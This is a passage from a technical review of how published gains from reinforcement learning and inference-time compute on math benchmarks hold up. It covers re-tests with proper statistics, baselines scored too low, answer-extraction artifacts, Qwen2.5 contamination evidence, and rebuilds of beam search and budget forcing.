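They also ran the same models on five computing clusters with different GPUs and memory. On AIME 2024, scores differed by up to 8 points for an Open-RS model and 6 for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Some of this is probably chance. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest and lowest ten-run averages from five identical clusters would typically differ by nearly 4 points. Changing the evaluation harness left one model's score at 26.6% and lowered another's from 22.2% to 17.7%. Each score is an average of only three runs, so the 4.5-point drop is weak evidence that the harnesses differ.

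### The re-test of published methods

Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested published models under one setup, with the same type of rented GPU, the same evaluation harness and ten runs on each small exam. They reported the average and standard deviation for each. To find out whether a gain over the baseline is larger than chance would produce, a reader can divide it by

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{10}},$$

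where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two standard deviations. Open-RS1 scored 28.9 ± 6.0 on AIME 2024 against the baseline's 28.7 ± 4.8. The gain is 0.2 points and its standard error is $\sqrt{(4.8^2+6.0^2)/10} = 2.4$, so there is no sign of an improvement. The 95% interval runs from about −5 to +5, which excludes the gains of 10 to 15% that the Open-RS group had reported. DeepScaleR scored 37.0 ± 6.6, a gain of 8.3 points with a standard error of 2.6, or 3.2 standard errors. Its interval runs from about 3 to 14 points.

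| Model | AIME 2024 | Gain | Gain in standard errors | Gain on AIME 2025 | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B (baseline) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | | | | |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | +0.2 | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | +1.0 | 0.5 | +2.4 | 0.9 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | +3.3 | 1.4 | +1.7 | 0.8 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | +6.0 | 2.6 | +1.7 | 0.7 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | +7.6 | 3.7 | +4.7 | 2.3 |
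| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | +8.3 | 3.2 | +8.0 | 3.7 |

This test accounts only for random variation between runs. Both models answered the same 30 questions, so treating their scores as coming from unrelated sets of questions would be too pessimistic. It would raise the standard error of DeepScaleR's gain to about 9 points and make the gain look like noise. Calculating the correct standard error requires question-by-question results, which a reader can extract from the outputs that Hochlehnert and colleagues released. Results on other exams offer some reassurance. DeepScaleR gained 8.0 points on the 30 new questions of AIME 2025 and 2.9 on MATH-500, although only 0.5 on a science test called Minerva.

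The test also doesn't account for the number of comparisons. The group compared nine reinforcement-learning models with this baseline, and the best of nine useless methods would sometimes appear to work. A gain of 3.2 standard errors has about a 0.5% chance of arising by luck in one comparison and about a 5% chance in at least one of nine. The test covered only one trained model, so it doesn't show that training again by DeepScaleR's method would help. It also can't distinguish better reasoning from familiarity with the questions.

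Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that DeepScaleR was the only one of the nine with robust gains, but their evidence for FastCuRL is nearly as strong. FastCuRL gained 7.3 points on AMC 2023, 3.0 on MATH-500 and 4.1 on OlympiadBench, another mathematics test. Each gain was at least four standard errors. The paper's opening chart compares improvements averaged over several runs with the range of the baseline's scores in single runs. All the improvements fall within that range, which suggests that none is significant, but the average of ten runs varies only about a third as much as a single run.

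Results differed for models that started from ordinary base models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3% on MATH-500, and three reinforcement-learning methods raised this to between 76.5% and 79.4%, still below the 82.9% scored by Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. Two of the methods, LIMR and Oat-Zero, gained 10.0 and 7.3 points on AIME 2024 but nothing measurable on AIME 2025, which is the study's best evidence that some methods had fitted older questions. Open-Reasoner-Zero was the exception, with a 7-billion-parameter model that beat the instruction-tuned version on every test but Minerva.

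The study also found that training on traces produced larger and more general gains than reinforcement learning. However, the 1.5-billion-parameter models had already learned from R1's traces before their reinforcement learning, so they had less left to gain.

### Baselines that score too low

Repeating a run many times does not help if the baseline's settings are wrong, because every run repeats the mistake. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. In most of them, the score before training was well below the model's official score or the one Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured. In several, the trained model still scored below the original model when the original was measured properly.

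The critique blamed different settings in different papers, according to *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains*, a summary by Baobao Algorithm Notes. One paper rewarded the model for its own confidence and tested it on GSM8K in an answer format that the untrained model did not follow. With the usual boxed format, the untrained model beat the trained one. Two papers ran the baseline at a temperature of 0.1. Another ran it at 0, which the documentation for its Qwen3 model advises against. Another gave the base model no worked examples, although the official score came from a prompt that included them. The critique also found the starting scores in a self-training paper suspiciously low, but could only suggest different settings as the cause.

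The best-documented case is *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B from a reported baseline of 49.4% on MATH-500. It reported a gain of 29.1 points from rewarding correct answers and 21.4 from rewarding answers at random. Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured the untrained model at 64.3%. Against that baseline, the gains shrink to 14.2 and 6.5 points, and a third model, rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, scores 1.1 points lower than the untrained model. Graphcore Research's review of the paper, also titled *Spurious Rewards*, notes the 15-point difference between the baselines and concludes that some of the gain remains after accounting for it.

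This subtraction mixes two setups, so it shows that the original gains are unreliable but not what the correct gains are. A better prompt might have raised the trained models' scores too. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not run the models again. They asked researchers to release their trained models and the individual answers behind each score, which would let others apply one setup before and after training. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested other methods this way, starting from the same base model, and found gains of 12 to 15 points on MATH-500, close to the corrected 14.2 for training on correct answers.

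In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team replied that Qwen2.5-Math-7B has no single correct baseline, because its score depends heavily on the prompt. They found that using a paragraph of meaningless placeholder text as the prompt raised its MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. This beat every standard prompt they tried, including the one from the Sober Look study. They also said their training results held across several prompts.

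The reply answers the charge that the group had simply made a mistake, but it strengthens the critics' main argument. An untrained model with a nonsense prompt reaches about 69%, close to the 71% that the group reported after random-reward training. If changing the prompt achieves nearly as much as training, the training may mainly have drawn out abilities that the model already had. In their February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues keep the original gains of 21.4 and 29.1 points, but now say that large gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". *Checking the Checkers* (2026) still treats it as an open question why random rewards help Qwen at all.

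### How an extraction rule can create a gain

A baseline can score too low because of the rule used to extract its answers. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured this effect by applying different extraction rules to the same answers from base models and from versions that other groups had trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning. One question from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, asks for a runner's average speed. The base model ends with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained model puts the letter B in a box. Both are right, but a rule that accepts only boxed answers marks the base model wrong.

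On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, that rule gave a gain of 30.6 points from training. A rule that accepts a stated answer in either form gave a gain of 9.8 points on the same text. The remaining 20.8 points, or 68% of the gain, reflect a change in where the model writes its answer. Under a third rule, which also searches the text for letters, the gain was only 1.0 point.

Lyu repeated this across three multiple-choice tests and four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. The average gain was 22.5 points with the extraction rules copied from public code and 4.0 points with the even-handed rule. Pooled over all the comparisons, 82% of the reported gain came from a change of format. The figure was 77% when separate language models read the answers in place of Lyu's rule.

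The effect has limits. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, both the base and the trained models boxed about 96% of the answers that Lyu's rule could read, so rules that look only in the box treated them equally. On a pair of 32-billion-parameter models, only about 2% of the gain came from format, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. Lyu had said in advance that a figure below 40% for this pair would limit the result to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. But the pair also had a different training recipe, so size may not be the explanation. The study did not reproduce any published score, and the 82% figure does not estimate how much of a published gain is false.

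Anyone who has both models' saved answers can apply Lyu's method by re-scoring them with a second extraction rule. A low share of base-model outputs in which the rule finds any answer is also a useful warning, and researchers can measure that share before they train anything.

### Newer models and larger tests

A second group, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), re-tested many of the same methods in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They averaged scores over 32 answers per question, using one prompt family and one marking program. The AIME 2024 scores below come from the original groups and the two independent re-tests.

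| Model | Published | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B (baseline) | | 28.7% | 31.15% |
| Open-RS3 | 46.70% | 29.7% | 30.94% |
| STILL-3 | 39.33% | 34.7% | 31.46% |
| DeepScaleR | 43.10% | 37.0% | 38.54% |
| Polaris-7B | 72.60% | | 66.46% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 78.60% | | 77.29% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 50.00% | | 51.56% |

Both re-tests found no gain for Open-RS3 and a gain of 7 to 8 points for DeepScaleR. STILL-3 gained 6.0 points in the first re-test but only 0.3 in the other. This drop is a reason to distrust a single result of 2.6 standard errors when it is picked from nine comparisons. Inflated scores were common, though the published scores of the last two models held up to within 2 points. Some of the gaps between published and re-tested scores arise because the original groups used different measures and numbers of answers.

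The Sober Look study's finding that reinforcement learning brings only modest gains does not hold for later models. In tests by Tu and colleagues, Skywork-OR1-7B scored 66.88% on AIME 2024 and 51.15% on AIME 2025, while DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size scored 53.23% and 38.96%. These gains of 12 to 14 points are far larger than chance variation across 32 runs would explain. Longer reasoning had an even larger effect. Switching on Qwen3-4B's reasoning mode raised its score from 21.88% to 72.40% on AIME 2024 and from 17.92% to 62.60% on AIME 2025. Careful statistics matter more for the smaller differences between reasoning methods than for gains of this size. *Mirage or Method* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines why such studies reach different conclusions about reinforcement learning, and points to how well the model already fits the task.

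On larger tests, random variation between runs can be negligible. *SOAR* (2026), which trains models to search for information, ran its method and an earlier one with four seeds each. The standard deviation between runs averaged at most 0.21 points, compared with a gain of 4.74 points. But a large test does not correct a badly measured baseline, so the reported gain can still be wrong even when it varies little between runs.

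Research published in 2026 still combines small exams with unequal settings. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, used AIME 2025 to test a method for shortening reasoning traces. One version of the method raised Qwen-4B from 30.0% to 33.3%, a difference of one question. The paper also states that, with matched reasoning lengths, the method can outperform Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it lists at 10.0% on AIME. Gemini's answers averaged 2,020 tokens, and two other large models averaged exactly 2,048 and scored zero, which suggests that a limit of 2,048 tokens cut them off. The small models trained with the new method had a limit of 8,192, and the 8-billion-parameter version that scored 33.3% used 3,276 tokens on average. More seeds would not make that comparison fair, because the large models appear to have run out of tokens before they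 could answer.

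## Checking whether the test problems were in the training data

Contamination means that test questions or their answers were in a model's training data. It inflates scores and can also inflate the gains measured for a new method. Suppose a model can work out 200 of 500 questions and has memorized the answers to another 100, but its solutions are so messy that it gives only 40 of the memorized answers. It scores 48%. A method that only tidied up its solutions could recover the other 60 and raise the score to 60%, although the model would be no better at unseen questions. Extra inference-time compute could have the same effect, because a partly memorized answer is more likely to appear in 64 attempts than in one. Repeating the test with more seeds does not fix this, because every run uses the same questions.

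When a developer publishes a model's weights but not its training data, outsiders can only infer contamination from the model's behavior. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series is the most closely studied case, and the investigation began with an odd training result.

### Training with random rewards

In May 2025, Shao and colleagues announced that training with random rewards had raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 15.8 points. Training with correct rewards raised it by 24.6, according to *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an Interconnects post by group member Nathan Lambert. The group's paper in June raised these figures to 21.4 and 29.1. Longer training probably explains most of the change for random rewards. The May chart showed results after 150 training steps, and the paper's chart showed results after 300. In the paper's data, the score with random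 rewards had risen from 49.4% to 65.0% by step 150, a gain of 15.6 points.

In this experiment a coin toss decides whether each answer earns 1 or 0. Since GRPO only compares answers with one another, random rewards should raise and lower a token's probability equally often and cancel out. Shao and colleagues traced the gain from random rewards to clipping, a rule that limits how far one round of training can move a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, once a probability has moved more than 20% from its starting value, only updates that push it back count. A token that starts at 0.5 has limits at 0.6 and 0.4, so clipping can correct it in either direction. A token that starts at 0.9 would have its upper limit at 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only correct it upward. Over many rounds, tokens that were already likely become even more likely. When the group switched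 clipping off, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain.

Training strengthened Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code in its solutions. The model cannot run the code, so it makes up the output. Before training, 65.0% of its MATH-500 answers contained Python, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the rest, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) After training with random rewards, up to 95.6% of answers contained Python. Making every answer begin with a sentence about using Python raised the model's score to 64.4% before this training. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Random rewards had little or no effect on the Llama and OLMo 2 models.

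Some details pointed to contamination. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answered well when the group changed the numbers in benchmark questions, but it stopped using code when they reworded the story around the numbers. Lambert suspected that Alibaba had trained it on copies of the test questions with different numbers, but said nobody could be sure without the training data. The gains from faulty rewards were also much smaller on AIME 2025, which the MAA wrote after the model's training data ended. Every kind of faulty reward changed the score there by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, while correct rewards did clearly better.

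### Completing truncated questions

In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (July 2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5 had seen the benchmark. They gave a model the first part of a question, let it continue with greedy decoding, and checked whether it reproduced the rest exactly. One MATH-500 question is "For how many positive integers n > 1 is 2²⁴ a perfect nth power?" Given only the words before "2²⁴", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and correctly answered 7. Llama 3.1 8B generated a different question, about divisors.

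The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a question exactly after seeing the first 60% of it.

| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B-Base | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 43.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 48.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 33.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
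| LiveMathBench, May 2025 edition | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced 273 of the 500 MATH questions but none of the questions from the two newer tests. Llama reproduced 19 of the MATH questions. If Qwen were just good at guessing how math questions end, it should have reproduced some of the newer ones too. This is strong evidence that much of MATH-500 was in Qwen's training data.

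The researchers also checked whether the continuation contained the right answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions correctly when given the first 60% of each question, compared with 72.2% when given the full text. The paper contrasts this with 2.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, but that comparison is uninformative because that model got only 1.6% right even with the full questions. The instruction-tuned Llama is a better control, and its accuracy dropped much more steeply than Qwen's, from 43.6% on full questions to 15.0% on truncated ones.

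### The same training on new arithmetic

The model's exposure to the questions does not prove that random rewards work by bringing out memorized answers. To test whether they do, the group repeated the training on problems that could not have leaked. A program combined whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into random arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps. The group trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions and tested it on 300 others, once with 5-step expressions and once with 10-step ones.

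One of their 5-step expressions comes to 8586.00036544592. A model would almost never match that exactly, so a reward of 1 or 0 would give it nothing to learn from. The group gave partial credit, using

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right),$$

where $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ the correct one and $\epsilon$ a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An answer of 8586.5 would earn about 0.75, and an answer of 9000 about 0.48.

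With correct rewards, the model improved steadily until its ordinary answers scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on 5-step problems, and these mostly disappeared on 10-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers caused performance to collapse. Wu and colleagues concluded that contamination rather than mathematical strength explained the gains on MATH-500.

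That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. Besides being new, the long decimal arithmetic problems require different skills from MATH-500, and the training used a different kind of reward. Random rewards might have failed because the model had no useful behavior on this task for them to strengthen.

### Memorized answers or existing ability

A different Wu led *Mirage or Method* (ICLR 2026), which tested that alternative. Wu and colleagues proposed that random rewards help when a model is already fairly capable at a task, whether or not it has seen the questions. They measured capability by the model's pass@k before training. They then looked for tasks on which a model was capable but showed no sign of contamination. One was the Operation part of KOR-Bench, a reasoning test whose questions define unfamiliar mathematical operations. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama 3.1 8B completed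 any truncated Operation question exactly.

| Model and task | Truncated questions completed (60% shown) | Before training | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 21.2% | 40.8% | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 0% | 27.2% | 82.4% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Puzzle | 0% | 0.8% | 16.8% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, MATH-500 | 3.8% (base model) | 32.5% | 38.6% | 26.8% |
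| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Operation | 0% (base model) | 60.4% | 76.0% | 69.2% |

Random rewards raised Qwen's score on Operation by 26.4 points and Llama's by 8.8, so they can help without contamination and outside the Qwen family. Correct rewards did better on every task in the study, and they were usually the only rewards that helped on tasks where the models started out weak.

The explanation does not fit every result. On BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, Qwen2.5-7B started at 45.2%, well above its 27.2% on Operation, yet random rewards lowered its BBH score by 12.5 points. The study classes BBH as a weak task for the model because of the model's pass@k on it, and the explanation would fail if ordinary accuracy were used instead. The truncated-question test can also miss questions that the model saw in different words.

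Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, examined what this training changes inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They measured perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to the model. On MATH-500, training with faulty rewards made the answers more predictable to Qwen but the text as a whole less predictable. For Llama, both became less predictable. The researchers took this to mean that Qwen was retrieving stored answers at the expense of its general command of language.

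They then looked for the part of the network responsible. They collected the MATH-500 questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and treated these as leaked. The trained model scored 98% on this set. When they restored the original weights in part of layers 18 to 20, the score fell to 86%, while accuracy on a comparison set from LiveMathBench stayed at 70%.

This evidence has two problems. First, a question that the model had learned to solve by reasoning would also go from wrong to right, so treating all such questions as leaked assumes part of the conclusion. Second, the untrained model scored 78% on the set, even though the group had chosen the questions because that model got them wrong. It may get many of them right on some attempts and wrong on others.

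A later, more careful test in the same paper uses a detector that reads the activity in layer 19 and weakens certain neurons there only when a question looks memorized. It acted on 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that had gone from wrong to right. Of the 128, 19 became wrong again and 109 stayed right. The detector acted on none of the 30 AIME 2025 questions and none of the 100 LiveMathBench questions. This suggests that some of the gain on MATH-500 depends on memorized material. Nineteen is probably an underestimate, since the group found that the stored answers are partly spread over other layers.

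*Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) provides further evidence of existing ability. It trained a version of OLMo 2 with random rewards on prompts with a mathematics instruction followed by random tokens instead of a question. Accuracy on separate questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The training prompts contained no mathematics problems, so the model must already have had the ability. The result also weakens the earlier impression that random rewards hardly ever help models outside the Qwen family.

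These studies all agree that random rewards bring out something the model learned in earlier training. They disagree about whether that is memorized answers, a useful habit such as writing code, or general ability. They also disagree about the effect of clipping. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that under random rewards, clipping mainly changes how varied the model's output is. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the studies cannot settle the matter because they used different prompts, clipping settings and models. There is strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math saw much of MATH-500, but memorization need not explain the whole gain, and the under-measured baseline discussed earlier explains some of it.

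### Leaks through shared datasets

Fine-tuning can also introduce contamination. After DeepSeek released R1, several groups published sets of mathematics problems with R1's reasoning traces. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* reviewed nine such projects and found that only two, Light-R1 and LIMO, explicitly reported that they had properly removed questions that overlap with common tests. The survey also mentions a decontamination step in its description of a third set, s1K-1.1, so the count of two may be too low.

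A test question in one source collection can end up in every training set built from it. Many sets took problems from NuminaMath, a large collection of competition problems, and Open-R1 took all 220,000 of its problems from a version of it. Wen, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Light-R1*, found tens of MATH-500 questions, either identical or with only the numbers changed, in open datasets including OpenThoughts, Open-R1 and Bespoke Stratos.

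*DeepMath-103K* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reported far more overlap. It pooled 2.87 million questions from the training portions of open datasets and found matches for 76.6% of MATH-500 and 90% of AIME 2024, whereas Wen and colleagues had found AIME 2024 clean. The two groups searched different collections and defined a match differently. Wen and colleagues looked for identical text after removing the digits, and for shared runs of 32 consecutive units of text. He and colleagues used a program to find the five test questions most similar to each training question, then asked a language model whether any was the same question or a paraphrase.

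The looser definition also catches questions that are only related. One published match pairs an AIME 2024 question with a forum post. The AIME question asks how many paths across an 8-by-8 grid change direction exactly four times. The post asks how many routes there are across a 20-by-20 grid, with no condition on turns. The answer to the post would not give the answer to the AIME question. The 90% figure therefore probably overestimates the share of leaked questions, although discarding too many questions does little harm when the goal is a clean training set.

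According to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), the makers of two later datasets, OpenMathReasoning and OpenThoughts3, removed questions that closely resembled test questions.

### What each check can miss

When the training data are public, an outsider can start by searching them for the test questions. Text matching takes little compute and finds copies. Removing digits first also finds copies with changed numbers. In an example from Lambert's post, two questions about the degree of a polynomial have different coefficients and exponents but become identical without their digits. Text matching misses paraphrases and translations. Comparing meanings finds more of these but also flags unrelated problems. A match shows only that the model could have seen the question. Checkers can estimate the effect on the score by comparing accuracy on matched and unmatched questions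 of similar difficulty.

Even if the fine-tuning set is clean, a model may have seen the test problems in pretraining. Wen and colleagues cleaned their data carefully, but their 32-billion-parameter model started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, whose pretraining data are not public. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B could complete a fifth of the truncated MATH-500 questions.

If the training data are hidden but the weights are available, the truncated-question test is the simplest option. It needs a comparison model and some questions newer than the model being tested, because some endings are easy to guess. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could not have seen the AIME 2025 questions, but it exactly completed 5 of the 30 when shown 80% of the text and none when shown 60%.

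A model can pass this test even if its training data included the problems. Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6% of the MATH-500 questions, but Qwen3-14B, which Alibaba made by training the base model further, completed only 7.4%. The further training made the model much less likely to recite questions it had already seen. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise found that brief reinforcement learning can hide the signs that contamination tests look for. Outsiders should therefore test the base model if the developer has released it.

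*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) checks for less obvious signs of contamination with CoDeC, a method that needs the model's token probabilities. CoDeC measures the model's confidence on a sample from a test set, then measures it again with other examples placed before the sample. The extra examples usually raise confidence on unfamiliar material and lower it on memorized material, so the contamination score is the share of samples on which confidence falls.

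Researchers can try such tests on fully open models, where they know the right result. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) applied a test that cuts off the model's reasoning to two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models that had trained on the MATH training questions. With accuracy as the signal, the test detected contamination with a confidence of 0.992 in OLMo 3 but only 0.879 in OLMo 2. Signals based on the models' probabilities gave at least 0.995 for OLMo 2, which shows that a single signal can miss a known case.

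Outsiders can also test a model on questions written after its release, which cannot have been in its training data. This works even for a model available only through a company's service. Newer questions may be harder, though, so a lower score alone is not evidence of contamination. Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 72.2% on MATH-500 to 7% on LiveMathBench, but Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which showed far less sign of contamination, also fell, from 43.6% to 3%. New tests are often small, and their questions can resemble older problems that the model did see. They also go out of date. AIME 2025 was a clean test for Qwen2.5, but developers of later models could have trained on it.

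To check claims about a new training method, Shao and colleagues recommend repeating the training with random rewards and using models from several families. If random rewards give nearly the same gain, the method's own rewards probably didn't cause the improvement. This control works without access to the training data, but it doesn't show whether the model had memorized the test.

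## Rebuilding sampling, search and long-reasoning methods from their papers

To check a claim about inference-time compute, an outsider needs a method they can run, as well as clean test questions and a fair baseline. Groups often publish a method without releasing their model or code, so outsiders have to reimplement it from the paper, usually for a different model.

### The DeepMind study

The best-documented rebuild began with a Google DeepMind study, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, August 2024). The study examined how a model should use a fixed amount of inference-time compute on a question. It tested two approaches on MATH-500 with PaLM 2, a Google model that outsiders can't download.

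One approach was to search with a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. The group first trained it on the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues had released, but best-of-N easily found solutions that it scored too highly. Those labels were for solutions written by GPT-4, which may have differed too much from PaLM 2's. The group then switched to automatic labels, estimating how good each step was by completing the solution many times from that point.

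Their beam search has a budget $N$ and a width $M$. With $N = 16$ and $M = 4$, the model writes 16 opening steps, the scoring model keeps the best 4, and the model writes 4 continuations of each, which makes 16 again. This repeats for up to 40 rounds. The program then applies weighted best-of-N to the finished solutions, adding up the scores of solutions with the same answer.

The other approach was revision. The group fine-tuned PaLM 2 on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one, to teach it to improve on its earlier attempts. At test time, this model turned about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones. The group therefore picked from all the attempts, by vote or with a scoring model, instead of submitting the last one.

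Which approach worked better depended on how hard the question was. The researchers sampled 2,048 answers to each question, sorted the questions into five equal groups by how often the model was right, and compared methods within each group. On the two easiest groups, beam search got worse as the budget grew, apparently because it found steps that the scoring model overrated. Some of its solutions ended in repetitive filler, and others were only a step or two long. Beam search beat best-of-N on the third and fourth groups. No method made much progress on the hardest group.

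Choosing the best method for each difficulty level nearly matched best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the answers, for instance 16 instead of 64. The paper's abstract gives the reduction as "more than 4×", while its discussion gives it as 2 to 4 times. Neither figure includes the 2,048 answers per question used to measure difficulty.

The study's other main claim is that a small model with extra inference-time compute can beat a model about 14 times larger. This comparison charges both models for training as well as for answering. Training a model with $P$ parameters on $D_{\text{train}}$ tokens takes about $6PD_{\text{train}}$ operations, and writing $D_{\text{answer}}$ tokens takes about $2PD_{\text{answer}}$. If the larger model has $M$ times as many parameters and answers each question once, the small model can match its total by using

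$$M + 3\,\frac{D_{\text{train}}}{D_{\text{answer}}}\,(M-1)$$

times as much compute on its answers. With $M = 14$, the allowance depends heavily on how much text the developer expects the model to write over its lifetime. If it will write 0.16 tokens for every training token, the small model gets about 258 answers per question. If it will write 22, the small model gets about 16. Snell and colleagues found that the small model usually won on easy and medium questions or when the expected use was low, and that the larger model was often the better investment otherwise.

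### Hugging Face's rebuild

Hugging Face rebuilt the search half of the study in December 2024 with open models, replacing PaLM 2 with Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters and using an existing open scoring model instead of training one. To combine the step scores into one score for a solution, the team tried the usual formulas and found, as Snell and colleagues had, that the score of the last step worked best. They copied the original settings for beam search. The rebuild shows that the method works on other models. However, the team thanks Snell and Aviral Kumar, another of the study's authors, for sharing implementation details, so the rebuild doesn't show that the paper alone was enough to reproduce the method.

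Two bugs in the handling of Llama's chat template delayed them by several days. Beam search stops the model at the end of each step, usually at a line break, and later asks it to continue from there. The template deleted line breaks from the end of the model's text, so the model continued from a step without its ending and produced odd output. The template and the vLLM engine also each added a start-of-text marker to the prompt, a fault that Pape and colleagues later found in Ollama. The doubled marker badly reduced accuracy, although the text still looked mostly coherent. Someone who missed either bug could easily have reported that search doesn't work on Llama.

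The team ran each method with five seeds and budgets from 1 to 256 answers per problem. For the 1-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, majority voting improved little after about 64 answers. Best-of-N did better, especially the weighted version, but it levelled off near 256 answers and remained less accurate than a single answer from the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Beam search matched best-of-N's 256-answer result with 16 answers, and matched the larger model with 32. The 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy eventually rose from about 30% to nearly 55%.

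The team then looked at the partial solutions that beam search had kept and found that they often all descended from one high-scoring step, so the search lost its variety. They therefore developed a variant called Diverse Verifier Tree Search. With a budget of 16 and a width of 4, it runs four separate searches that can't displace one another. The variant did better than ordinary beam search at large budgets and worse at small ones.

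The 3-billion-parameter Llama scored higher than the 70-billion-parameter one by using the best search method for each difficulty level. The team sorted the problems by how often the model got them right, which requires knowing the answers, so a user with new problems couldn't reproduce this system exactly. Snell and colleagues had the same problem, but they also tested a version that estimated difficulty from the scoring model, and it did nearly as well at small compute budgets.

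Snell and colleagues also used one half of the questions to choose the best method for each level and tested it on the other. Hugging Face's write-up describes no such split, so its published curve is probably somewhat too high, because the option that scores best may do so partly by luck. The gap between the 3-billion and 70-billion-parameter models may well be larger than this bias.

| Claim by Snell and colleagues | What Hugging Face found | Status |
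|---|---|---|
| The last step's score is the best way to rate a solution | The same | Confirmed on other models |
| Beam search beats best-of-N at small budgets | Beam search with 4 answers matched best-of-N with 16 | Confirmed |
| Beam search loses its advantage at large budgets | True on easy problems, but overall 16 answers matched 256 | Partly confirmed |
| No method helps much on the hardest fifth of questions | Beam search helped there too | Not confirmed |
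| Choosing a method by difficulty saves up to four times the answers | Choosing by difficulty helped, without a separate set of test questions | Similar result, weaker test |
| A small model can beat one 14 times larger at equal total compute | A small model beat one 22 times larger, without matching compute | Similar result, different claim |
| A model fine-tuned to revise benefits from sequential attempts | Not attempted | Untested |

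The 14-fold and 22-fold comparisons are easy to confuse. Hugging Face didn't count training compute for either model or give them equal compute for generating answers. Measured roughly as parameters times tokens, generating 256 answers with the smaller model takes about 11 times as much compute as generating one with the 70-billion-parameter model, not counting scoring.

The disagreements about large budgets and hard problems could come from the scoring models or from the models that wrote the answers. The hardest fifth of problems for PaLM 2 may not be as hard for it as the hardest fifth for a small Llama are for that model. Neither group ran the other's setup. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that the best method depends heavily on the model, the scoring model and the difficulty of the problems, which makes both explanations plausible. It also reports a 1-billion-parameter model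 beating one with 405 billion on MATH-500, so Hugging Face's result isn't isolated.

### Budget forcing, step by step

Budget forcing, the method in *s1*, is much easier to rebuild than beam search because it needs no scoring model and changes how a reasoning model generates text in only two ways. To shorten a reasoning trace, the software inserts the end-of-reasoning marker and "Final Answer:" once the trace reaches a set length. To lengthen one, it blocks that marker and inserts a word such as "Wait". Muennighoff and colleagues compared several versions of the method.

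| What the software did | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the model stop when it wanted to | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Blocked the stop twice, inserted nothing | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| Blocked it twice, inserted "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| Blocked it twice, inserted "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
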